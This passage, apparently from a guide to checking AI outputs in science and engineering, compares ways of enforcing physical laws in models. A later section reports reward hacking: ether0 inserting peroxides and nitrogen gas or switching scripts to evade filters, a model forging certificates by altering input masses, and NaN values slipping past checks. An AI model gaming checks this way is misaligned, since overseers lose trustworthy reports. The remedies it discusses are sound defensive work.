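The pass rates above for AI-designed parts and power schedules come from comparisons with calculations, so they don't validate the models. To validate the model of the post, engineers could load real posts from above and from the side, then compare the measured bending with the prediction. Grid operators could compare predicted flows with measured ones, including during heavy demand and after a line has failed.

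ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 1 Credibility* (2025) covers whether validation conditions are relevant enough to those the real system will face. Tests of a post under vertical loads would not justify using it where vehicles might hit it. The module also covers what would happen if the simulation were wrong. A bracket for a bookshelf and one for an aircraft engine could pass the same stiffness check, but the engine bracket would need far more physical testing before use.

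## Is it better to build the law into the model than to check afterwards?

Some models in earlier sections can't break a particular law. Examples include co-folding models with a Gauss-Seidel projection and force fields that calculate forces from an energy. Building a law into a model means fewer outputs to discard, but it removes a way to notice mistakes.

### Three ways to make flows add up

Suppose 10 litres of water enter a junction each second and leave through three pipes. A model predicts outflows of 4, 4 and 5, which add up to 13. The developer can deal with this in three ways.

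**Penalty.** The developer adds the squared excess to the error that training minimises. If a model trained on the data alone predicts 4, 4 and 5, adding a penalty with the same weight as the data changes the predictions to 3.25, 3.25 and 4.25, which add up to 10.75. With ten times the weight, the total is 10.1. Increasing the weight further brings the total closer to 10, but never exactly to it.

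To satisfy the law by construction, the model predicts only the first two flows, and the program calculates the last one as 10 − 4 − 4 = 2. *Machine learning with hard constraints* uses the same approach for three values with a fixed sum.

**Projection.** The program finds the nearest valid point, as in the earlier example of the three tanks. *Theory-guided hard constraint projection (HCP)* (2020) gives the matrix for laws of the form Aw = b, which leads to

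w* = w − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Aw − b)

Here A is the row (1, 1, 1) and b is 10, so the program subtracts a third of the excess from each flow and returns 3, 3 and 4.

The table shows the total squared error of each answer if only one of the three original predictions was wrong.

| True flows | Uncorrected (4, 4, 5) | Construction (4, 4, 2) | Projection (3, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 5 | 9 | 18 | 6 |
| 4, 1, 5 | 9 | 18 | 6 |
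| 4, 4, 2 | 9 | 0 | 6 |

Construction gives a perfect answer if the last flow was the wrong one. If another flow was wrong, construction doubles the squared error, because it makes the last flow wrong by the same amount. Projection reduces the squared error a little, whichever flow was wrong. By Pythagoras's theorem, the original squared error (9) equals the squared size of the correction (3) plus the remaining squared error (6). The same relation holds for any linear law that the true values obey.

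### What a balanced answer hides

The projected answer is 3, 3 and 4 whichever flow was wrong. It always balances, so it hides a mistake that someone could have detected from 4, 4 and 5. Once a program enforces a law, a violation of that law can no longer warn of an error. A penalty weakens the warning without removing it. In the example, it cuts the excess from 3 to 0.75, which a check with a tolerance of 1 would miss.

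This would not matter if enforcing the law also removed the error. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, give an equation that shows why it usually doesn't. For three flows with errors e₁, e₂ and e₃, it becomes

(e₁ + e₂ + e₃)² = e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + 2(e₁e₂ + e₁e₃ + e₂e₃)

The left side is the squared violation. Enforcing the law sets it to zero, but this only requires the errors to cancel. If the true flows are 1, 4 and 5, the projected answer has errors of 2, −1 and −1, which cancel even though all three flows are wrong.

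### Keeping the size of the correction

One reply is that the program can record how far it moved the prediction and use that distance as the warning. Chemical engineers have long done something similar with measurements. *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks* (Tamhane and Mah, 1985) discusses how to adjust measured flows so that they balance, and how to detect gross errors. Random noise explains a small adjustment, but a large one may mean that a meter is broken.

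*Constraint-Aware Neurosymbolic Uncertainty Quantification with Bayesian Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2026) applies this idea to neural networks by adding a multiple of the squared correction to the variance of each prediction. If a flow has a variance of 1, the squared correction is 3 and the multiplier is 1, the variance becomes 1 + 3 = 4, so the stated uncertainty doubles from ±1 to ±2.

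Without this adjustment, projection makes predictions look more certain. If the three flows have independent uncertainties of ±1, projection reduces each to ±0.82 and the uncertainty of their total to zero. These reductions are the same whether the total before projection was 10.1 or 100.

The reply works if the developer adds the projection to a model that has already finished training. The correction then contains the same information as an ordinary check and misses the same errors. For example, if the model predicts flows of 1, 4 and 5 when the true flows are 4, 4 and 2, the correction is zero.

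The size of the correction may not indicate the size of the error if the developer trains the model with the projection in place. If training scores only the projected answer, raw outputs of 4, 4 and 5 get the same score as 104, 104 and 105, because both project to 3, 3 and 4. *Learning Under Laws* (2025) describes training that also penalises violations, so the model learns to produce outputs that need less correction, until projecting changes nothing and the correction is zero for both right and wrong answers.

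Jabbary and Ghanavati use the residual of their airflow predictions as a warning. They also tested it as a target for corrections, but rejected it. They calibrate their error bands on the corrected predictions because correction changes the distribution of errors. A developer who adds a correction step therefore has to recalibrate any existing warning.

### Projection for springs and a plasma

*Physics-consistent machine learning* (Valente, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested projection on two weights joined by springs. A neural network predicted their positions and velocities 50 milliseconds ahead, then used that prediction as the next input. After each step, the program moved the prediction to the nearest state with the same energy as at the start. The table shows the typical energy error over one run of 165 steps.

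| Method | Energy error |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.80 J |
| Network trained with a penalty | 0.82 J |
| Plain network with projection | 0.00002 J |

Across 100 runs from different starting points, projection reduced the average errors in the positions and velocities by 17% to 42%. The overall error fell in 96% of the runs, but all four quantities improved in only 60%. Projection probably helps here because it uses the exact starting energy throughout, while the network's only input is its latest prediction, which may have drifted.

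The team's other test used an oxygen plasma, a gas in which electricity has freed some electrons from their molecules. A network used the pressure, current and tube radius to predict 17 quantities, including temperatures and the densities of different particles. The projection enforced the ideal gas law, the relation between current and moving electrons, and the balance of positive and negative charge.

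Projection reduced the violations more than a billionfold, but the average error across the 17 quantities fell by only about 2.5%. The three quantities that improved substantially all appear directly in the laws. Ordinary oxygen molecules make up 88% of the gas, so the gas law mainly corrects their density. The current law corrects the density of electrons. The charge balance ties the density of the main positive ion to that of the electrons, so the ion's density improved much only when the program enforced both the current law and the charge balance.

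For those three quantities, a network trained on 50 examples with projection was about as accurate as one trained on 200 without it. The advantage shrank for larger networks, which were already accurate.

The correct answers in both tests came from simulations that use the same laws, so the tests can't show what happens when a law is wrong. Valente and colleagues caution that projection works only if the prediction is already fairly close. For nonlinear laws, there may be several valid points nearby. *Neural DAEs* (2022) reports that projection at the end of a network can fail to converge when the prediction is far off, and that spreading the projection through the network's layers generally worked better.

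When several laws apply, a developer can enforce some and keep the others as checks. In the plasma, for example, a program could enforce the current and charge laws and then check the result against the gas law.

### A climate network that closes its budgets

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells too large to show individual clouds. Beucler and colleagues trained networks to predict how small-scale air movement and clouds redistribute heat and water in a column of air. Without built-in constraints, these networks did not conserve energy or water. In a long climate simulation, the resulting false heating could exceed the warming from greenhouse gases.

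The team built four conservation laws into one network, which predicted 214 quantities directly and calculated the last four from the laws. The network satisfied the laws to about a billionth of a percent, and its squared error was within 3% of the best unconstrained network's. When the team instead used a penalty for breaking the laws, they had to trade accuracy against conservation, because the prediction error grew as they gave the laws more weight.

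The calculated quantities were less accurate than the others, as in the example of the three flows, where independent errors of ±1 in the first two combine to give an error of ±1.4 in the last. When the team used the laws to calculate heating and moistening at a middle level of the atmosphere, the errors at that level were unusually large. When they used the lowest level instead, the excess error in the heating moved there. Giving the calculated quantities more weight in training removed the problem.

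Enforcing energy conservation also improved the network's predictions of the total heating term in the energy budget, but not of the separate parts of that term. The team warns that a network that satisfies the laws may still do badly in a climate warmer than the one it was trained on.

### Why Hamiltonian networks are accurate

A Hamiltonian neural network predicts one number, H, from the positions q and momenta p of a system, and calculates the motion from its slopes:

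dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

H can't change over time, because its rate of change is (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, introduced the design and found that it trained faster and generalised better than a regular network. Many researchers attributed both improvements to energy conservation.

But H need not be the true energy. The first section described a weight on a spring that oscillated five times too fast. Its motion satisfies these equations exactly, with H equal to five times the true energy.

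Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, tested which part of these networks' design makes them accurate. They compared Hamiltonian networks with ordinary networks that predict rates of change, using simulated chains of pendulums and weights on springs. The Hamiltonian networks predicted the motion better, but when a Hamiltonian and an ordinary network predicted it equally well, they were about equally bad at conserving the true energy. In both, the energy error grew steadily with time.

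The team then trained ordinary networks with a penalty that pushed them towards Hamiltonian motion, but this made almost no difference to accuracy. It did help to use the much simpler rule that position changes at a rate equal to velocity, which leaves the network only the acceleration to predict. With this rule, ordinary networks matched Hamiltonian ones on many systems. The same rule singled out the correct motion of the spring in the first section.

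Hamiltonian networks kept an advantage for systems described by angles, such as chains of pendulums. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to the formula for the energy of those systems, which is much shorter than the formulas for the accelerations and so easier to learn. A model that conserves energy may therefore be accurate because of another part of its design.

### Two curves that depend on each other

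Chemical engineers who separate liquids by distillation need to know how readily each one evaporates from a mixture. In an ideal mixture, this is proportional to the liquid's share of the molecules. The activity coefficient, γ, is the factor by which a real mixture differs from the ideal. For two liquids with shares x₁ and x₂, the Gibbs–Duhem equation links the two coefficients at constant temperature and pressure:

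x₁ · d(ln γ₁)/dx₁ + x₂ · d(ln γ₂)/dx₁ = 0

The curves ln γ₁ = x₂² and ln γ₂ = x₁² pass the check for every mixture. Since x₂ = 1 − x₁, their slopes with respect to x₁ are −2x₂ and 2x₁, and these sum to zero when each is weighted by its liquid's share of the mixture. For example, when the first liquid makes up 30% of the mixture, the sum is 0.3 × (−1.4) + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0. If the second curve were ln γ₂ = 2x₁² instead, the sum at that mixture would be 0.42 and the pair would fail.

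Rittig, Felton and colleagues (2023), in *Gibbs-Duhem-Informed Neural Networks for Binary Activity Coefficient Prediction*, found that ordinary neural networks predicted the coefficients accurately but often broke the Gibbs-Duhem equation. Sometimes the predicted curves for both components rose together, which is impossible because the equation's two terms then can't cancel.

Penalizing violations during training reduced them, but it could also make predictions less accurate or increase violations outside the training data. A heavy penalty cut one network's violation from 0.248 to 0.002 but raised its prediction error from 0.082 to 0.680. Heavy penalties made some networks predict flat curves, which satisfy the equation because both slopes are zero. Another network closely satisfied the equation only at the proportions in its training data, where its violation was 0.013. At other proportions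 its violation was 0.410, compared with 0.220 without any penalty. Applying the penalty at random proportions as well reduced the 0.410 to 0.015.

The alternative is to predict a single quantity, the excess Gibbs energy, and calculate both coefficients from it. If g is this energy divided by the gas constant and the temperature, and g′ is its slope with respect to x₁, then

ln γ₁ = g + x₂g′ and ln γ₂ = g − x₁g′

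The slopes of these two curves are x₂g″ and −x₁g″, so the terms of the Gibbs–Duhem equation cancel for any g. In *Thermodynamics-Consistent Graph Neural Networks*, Rittig and Mitsos (2024) compared this design with earlier networks on calculated data for 40,000 mixtures. The table gives the errors in ln γ. Its last column covers mixtures with only a trace of one liquid, a case left out of the training data.

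| Network | Gibbs–Duhem violation | Error, known mixtures | Error, new mixtures | Error, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.212 | 0.088 | 0.114 | 0.514 |
| Penalty | 0.032 | 0.081 | 0.105 | 0.374 |
| Construction | 0.000 | 0.068 | 0.114 | 0.504 |

Building the law into the model gave the best predictions for known mixtures, but for new mixtures it did no better than the plain network. When one component was present only in traces, it did far worse than training with a penalty for breaking the law. The model with the law built in had curves that bent sharply where it had no data, while the penalty seems to have encouraged smoother curves. Rittig and Mitsos call the trace test artificial because such measurements are available for training in practice.

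HANNA (Specht, Nagda and colleagues, 2024) is a similar network trained on experimental data. It multiplies its first estimate of the energy by x₁x₂, which makes the result zero for a pure liquid. It also multiplies by a measure of how different the two molecules are, so that a "mixture" of water with water behaves as pure water.

HANNA was more accurate than UNIFAC, the standard method in industry, on 1,658 mixtures that both could handle. Its average error was below 0.1, roughly the experimental uncertainty, for 74% of the mixtures, compared with 54% for UNIFAC. But UNIFAC also satisfies the Gibbs–Duhem equation exactly, so consistency can't explain the difference.

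The equation also doesn't determine whether two liquids mix. If you multiply both curves in the first pair above by 3, they still satisfy the equation, but the liquids would separate into layers like oil and water. *Thermodynamically consistent machine learning model for excess Gibbs energy* (Hoffmann, Specht and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer version of HANNA on pairs of liquids known to separate. HANNA predicted the separation for 83% of them. For the other 17%, its predictions were thermodynamically consistent but missed the separation.

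### When the law does not hold

Enforcement does the most damage when the developer has the wrong law. Suppose the junction with three pipes has a leak, so that the true outflows are 3, 3 and 3.4. A model predicts all three correctly. Their total is 9.4 and the inflow is 10, so the program adds 0.2 to each outflow, giving 3.2, 3.2 and 3.6. The answer now balances, but every outflow is wrong. A check that only reported the missing 0.6 would have given someone a reason to look for the leak.

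A built-in conservation law causes errors when it treats an open system as a closed one. A swinging pendulum loses energy to the air, so a model that must conserve the pendulum's energy can never bring it to rest. Gruver and colleagues found that Hamiltonian networks without an extra term for outside forces fitted such systems poorly. On simulated robots, which have motors and touch the ground, Hamiltonian networks did worse than ordinary ones in every case. The climate network avoids this problem because its laws include the sunlight, evaporation and rain that cross the column's boundaries.

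A correct law can also become inaccurate at the model's resolution. In the earlier example of a chemical in a pipe, the correct solution left a residual when the grid points were one unit apart. The decaying curve that leaves no residual on that grid falls to 0.414 after one unit and 0.071 after three, but the true values are 0.368 and 0.050. Forcing the residual to zero would replace a correct prediction with one that is 43% too high after three units.

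## Can an AI pass the check without solving the problem?

Most of the error rates in earlier sections come from models that were not trained to pass the check in question. Training a model to pass a check can make those rates useless, because the model then produces more answers that the check misjudges.

Suppose a model answers a hard problem 1,000 times. One answer is correct, 10 are wrong but pass through a loophole in the check, and the other 989 are wrong and fail. A developer then trains the model by rewarding every answer that passes, which makes passing answers more likely. The table shows the result if training continues until every answer passes and the ratio of correct answers to loophole answers stays the same.

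| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 91 |
| Wrong, but passes | 10 | 909 |
| Wrong, and fails | 989 | 0 |
| Share of wrong answers caught | 99% | 0% |

Training increased the number of correct answers from one to 91, but the check no longer catches any wrong answers, although nobody changed it. Loopholes matter most on hard problems, where correct answers are rare. On an easier problem, with 500 correct answers and 10 loophole answers at the start, only 2% of the final answers would be wrong.

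This is reward hacking, where the model scores highly without solving the problem. The term doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive anyone. In the example, training reinforced whatever passed the check.

A catch rate measured on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in training. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, describes two other ways to test a verifier. Developers can train a model using the verifier and measure how well the model then does the real task, or they can search for inputs that the verifier scores wrongly.

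### Simulated creatures and scoring models

Reward hacking is older than language models. In the 1990s, Karl Sims used simulated evolution to produce virtual creatures that could swim. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes how some of the creatures moved by quickly twitching small body parts. This worked only because of an error in the simulator, which used the Euler method to calculate motion at each step from the velocities and forces at the start of that step.

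A weight on a spring shows why fast twitching helps. If the weight swings at rate ω and each step has length h, one Euler step changes the position x to x + hωv and the scaled velocity v to v − hωx. The energy is proportional to x² + v², so each step multiplies it by 1 + h²ω². The results for steps of 0.01 seconds are below.

| Swing rate ω | Energy growth per step | Energy after one second |
|---|---|---|
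| 1 per second | 0.01% | 1.01 times the original |
| 20 per second | 4% | 50 times the original |

A developer who tested the simulator on slow movements would hardly notice the error. Evolution favoured faster creatures, including those that got their energy from the error. After patches removed such exploits, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Programs that design molecules can similarly exploit a scoring model. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues explain in *Avoiding Reward Hacking in Multi-Objective Molecular Design* (2024) that such models often make inaccurate predictions for molecules very different from their training data. Suppose a model is trained on molecules with up to three hydroxyl groups and learns that each extra group makes a molecule more soluble. A design program might then propose a molecule with fifteen, where the pattern may no longer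 hold. One defence is to accept a prediction only within the model's applicability domain, the range of molecules for which it is reliable. A designer who wants several properties at once may need several scoring models, and their domains may not overlap.

### When more search makes designs worse

A genetic circuit is a set of genes that makes a cell follow a logical rule, such as producing a protein only when two chemicals are present. A program can verify that a circuit follows the right rule, but many combinations of genes pass this check, so designers use a simulator to rank them.

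*Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) measures how much is lost by choosing designs with a low-compute simulator. A more detailed reference model scores every design. Regret is the gap between the best score and the score of the design that the low-compute simulator ranks highest, divided by the range of scores. If reference scores run from 20 to 100 and the chosen design scores 60, the regret is 40/80 = 0.5. Across 72 combinations of gene library, circuit and reference model, the average regret was 0.37, and only six combinations had none.

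Flynn then had language models search for designs, without any further training.

| Use of the cheap score | Regret, least search | Regret, most search |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the score and revises its design | 0.602 | 0.742 |
| Model sees the scores and evolves a set of designs | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| Program picks the best of several designs by Haiku 4.5 | 0.901 | 0.782 |
| Program picks the best of several designs by Opus 4.5 | 0.880 | 0.885 |

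More search raised the average regret when the model was given the low-compute score, but not when the score was used only to choose among finished designs. Regret was higher throughout in the second case, however, so the figures don't show that feedback is worse overall.

A second experiment judged the same designs against two references. The first was the burden that a circuit places on the cell's growth, which the fast simulator does not model. The simulator's top-scoring design was not the best by this measure, and regret rose from 0.558 to 0.674 with more search. The second reference was how clearly the circuit's on and off states differ. For this circuit, the simulator's top-scoring design was also the best by that measure, and regret fell from 0.313 to 0.199 with more search.

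Opus 4.5 found the circuit that the low-compute simulator ranked highest in 86% of runs, compared with 60% for the weaker Haiku 4.5. Opus's regret was 0.053 higher, though this difference is barely distinguishable from chance. The reference model combines laboratory measurements of individual genetic components, but nobody tested the complete circuits in cells, so the true regret could differ.

### ether0's peroxides and nitrogen gas

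ether0 is a chemistry language model from the research organisation FutureHouse. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, describe how they trained it by reinforcement learning on 640,730 problems with automatic verifiers. For most of the training, a correct answer in the right format earned 1 and any other answer earned 0.

*ether0*, a 2025 announcement by Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, describes a task that asks for a molecule with a given formula, such as C₂₇H₃₇N₃O₄. That formula belongs to a real molecule, but the verifier tests only whether the answer has the right atom counts and is a plausible molecule.

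A check that covers only atom counts and valence rules is easy to pass without solving the problem. Oxygen forms two bonds, so a model can insert an oxygen atom into any single bond without changing the valence of the other atoms. In SMILES, ethanol (C₂H₆O) is CCO. If the task asks for C₂H₆O₂, the model can add one letter and write CCOO. This is a peroxide, a compound with a weak bond between two oxygen atoms. Many peroxides are unstable or explosive. Ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of many antifreezes, has the same formula and is stable.

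Narayanan's team found that its early plausibility checks allowed such answers. The model could add peroxides to reach the required number of oxygens, or add hydrazines, which contain two bonded nitrogens, to make a molecule more soluble. Hand-written rules, machine-learning models and a standard drug-likeness score were all vulnerable to this.

The team adopted a check that breaks a molecule into its rings and into small fragments, each made up of an atom and its neighbours up to two bonds away. Every piece must occur in at least one molecule from a large collection, which the team had filtered for evidence that chemists had made the molecules. This blocks any trick that needs an unfamiliar piece, whereas a rule against peroxides blocks only one known trick. However, the check also rejects good molecules that contain a new kind of ring.

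Familiar pieces can still make an undesirable molecule. ether0's answers contained too many nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but which drug designers prefer to avoid. The team used two further measures:

- **Filtering.** ether0 learned partly from the answers of earlier, specialised models. For four kinds of task, the team removed answers with nitro groups, peroxides, hydrazines or three other unwanted features. It could not do this for the task of completing a partial molecule, because too few answers would have been left.
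- **A late bonus.** In the last 50 of 434 steps of the final training run, a correct answer without these features earned an extra point.

Another task asks for a one-step recipe for a target molecule. The notes to Latent Space's *Automating Science*, an interview with the ether0 developer Andrew White, list some of the loopholes his team met. The model proposed compounds with six nitrogens, which a *Nature* paper that year showed to be possible only under extreme conditions. It also added nitrogen gas, which takes no part in the reaction but is easy to buy, so it could satisfy a rule that a recipe must include a purchasable ingredient. The model then used acid–base reactions that move a single atom. Such a recipe can start from the target molecule with one hydrogen ion added or removed, which is little help to a chemist who doesn't know how to make the target.

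White eventually built a huge catalogue of purchasable compounds and announced a long essay on the team's efforts to prevent reward hacking (White, 2025). In the published version of the task, every starting material must be in the catalogue, and a model called the Molecular Transformer must predict that the reaction produces the target.

That verifier can also be wrong. On the team's own test, the Molecular Transformer predicted the correct product for 64.1% of reactions. Some of the rewarded recipes would therefore probably fail in a laboratory, and training reinforces them just as it does the good ones.

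### A checker that trusted the model's numbers

A model can also exploit a check without being trained on it, if it can choose the check's input. Vyas and Stoev studied this with Physics-Anchored Certification (PHACT), in which a language model proposes a design and a separate program tests it. The program can certify the design, declare the goal impossible, or return an inconclusive result. If a design fails, the program reports which law the design broke and by how much, and the model can try again.

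The researchers wrote 50 feasible goals and 25 impossible ones in five fields, including drone design, DNA chemistry and electronics. Gemini 2.5 Flash met 26 of the feasible goals by itself and 44 with PHACT. Of the six failures with PHACT, two runs timed out, three stalled without a verdict, and one ended with the model wrongly declaring the goal impossible, so none produced a false certificate.

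The impossible goals revealed a loophole. One of them concerns the chirp mass of two black holes, which largely determines how quickly the pitch of their gravitational waves rises as they spiral together. For masses m₁ and m₂, it is

(m₁m₂)^0.6 / (m₁ + m₂)^0.2

For masses of 36 and 29 times the Sun's, this gives 64.7/2.30 = 28.1 solar masses. The model's goal was to verify the false claim that this pair's chirp mass is 50.

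One of the two checkers that Vyas and Stoev compared accepts two masses and a claimed chirp mass from the model and tests whether they agree. The model can pass by changing the masses. If it claims a chirp mass of 50 solar masses, for example, it can submit two black holes of 57.4 solar masses each, which do have that chirp mass. The checker then issues a certificate for the wrong pair of black holes.

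The safer checker reads the masses 36 and 29 from the goal, and the model can't change them. It calculates the chirp mass itself, gets 28.1 and refuses the certificate.

| Checker | Test | False certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the model's values | Three astrophysics goals, five runs each | 10 of 15 |
| Accepts the model's values | The same goals, with more random answers | 6 of 15 |
| Accepts the model's values | All 25 impossible goals, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 25 |
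| Accepts the model's values | All 25 impossible goals, Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 25 |
| Calculates from fixed inputs | Four tests combined | 0 of 80 |

The checker that failed had an interface problem. The instruction not to change the masses appeared only in the model's prompt, so the checker could not enforce it. Its calculation was already correct, so more accurate physics would not have helped.

Software developers use the same principle. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes tasks in which an agent must upgrade a program to a new version of a framework. The verifier reads the version number from the running program instead of from a configuration file, which the agent could edit without doing the upgrade.

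### Is forgery impossible by construction?

Vyas and Stoev say that the safer checker makes this kind of forgery impossible by construction. They are right about the chirp-mass goal, because a model that can't write the masses or the result can't falsify them. But the certificate still depends on the equations, the code and the description of the goal being correct.

The description is probably the weakest part, because someone has to tell the checker which quantities are fixed. If they mark the two masses as free, the model can again pass the check by changing them. In the tests, the researchers wrote all 75 goals and decided which ones were possible. Real requests are often vaguer, and the planning model in the Judge Agent study sometimes turned vague requests into incorrect equations.

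The equations have limits too, as in the earlier example of the drug suspension. The program's formula for gravitational waves may be less accurate when the black holes are about to merge.

A system can also avoid false certificates by never reaching a verdict, though this makes it useless. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, stalled on all 25 impossible goals, so it produced no false certificates, even with the checker that accepted its values.

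The evidence comes from a small study. The 15 trials that produced 10 false certificates used only three goals, and the researchers report that repeated runs at this setting produced identical tool calls, so the result may amount to little more than two goals out of three. The formulas are also simple. For two of the five fields, a short program with no language model solved all 14 problems the researchers tried. Both researchers work for Heysuvi Labs, which funded the study and offers a product based on PHACT. They have released the code and data, so others can check the certificates.

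### Which remedies work under pressure?

Developers often fix loopholes one at a time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that this approach will eventually fail because it sets human effort against AI systems whose ability to search is growing exponentially. In a small example of the problem, ether0 began using Cyrillic characters in its written reasoning after a filter removed reasoning that contained Arabic ones.

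Developers can at least look for loopholes before training starts. *Multi-step SWE* attacked its own verifiers with submissions designed to earn rewards without doing the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes systems that automate this, alternating between finding exploits and fixing them.

Some loopholes come from computer arithmetic. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide to the company's AlphaEvolve search system, warns that a search may find them. For example, dividing zero by zero can produce a special value called "not a number". In most programming languages, testing whether this value is greater than 0.01 returns "false", so a check that rejects a design only if its residual is greater than 0.01 would accept one whose residual is "not a number". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* closes this loophole by allowing only finite values to earn a reward.

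The guide also warns that a search may return a design that breaks a constraint if the penalty is too small. Suppose the best valid design scores 7, and an invalid one scores 10 but breaks the constraint by 2 units. The search will select the invalid design unless the penalty is more than 1.5 points per unit of violation.

**Independent second checks.** A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. For example, Flynn tried methods that account for uncertainty in the fast simulator, including some that penalise designs on which different versions of the simulator disagree. Of 608 selections, 61 improved, 137 got worse and 410 stayed the same. This is unsurprising for growth burden, which every version leaves out. Even a good second check can lose its value if it becomes part of the reward, because training then favours wrong answers that pass both checks.

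A developer can hold one check out of training and use it only to monitor the model. If the reward rises while the held-out score falls, the model has probably found a loophole. The held-out check must measure something the reward doesn't. For example, if a model is rewarded for correct atom counts and valences, a stability calculation could reveal that it is producing more peroxides. But if the developer trains 20 versions of the model and keeps the one with the best held-out score, the selection starts to favor versions that benefit from errors in that check too.

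The hidden test cases in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* work similarly. A solver that always predicts an empty channel has no residual, but it scores badly if the hidden solution contains dye. This method requires problems with known answers.

Flynn also tested ways to divide a fixed amount of computing between the low-compute simulator and the reference model. The best simple rule used about a third of it to re-score the low-compute simulator's top designs.

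| Use of the budget | Average excess regret |
|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 0.305 |
| Reference model only | 0.034 |
| Cheap simulator, then re-scoring | 0.016 |

Re-scoring did better than the low-compute simulator in 330 of 360 cases. Compared with the reference model alone, it did better in 161, tied in 37 and did worse in 162, so its lower average comes from avoiding some large losses. Flynn chose the one-third share using the same data, so that share may work less well for other circuits.

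**Experiments on a sample.** Wan and colleagues found that the cheaper and more readily available a robot verifier is, the less its scores can be trusted. Laboratory tests are expensive, but they do not depend on a simulator's equations. Suppose a chemist makes 60 randomly chosen molecules from those that a check accepted, and all 60 work. If 5% of the accepted molecules were bad, this result would have less than a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046), so the true share is probably lower. The chemist should test some of the highest-scoring molecules separately, because a search that exploits errors in the score tends to push overrated designs to the top. If the developer trains the model further against the same check, the chemist will need a new sample, because the model may have found a new loophole.
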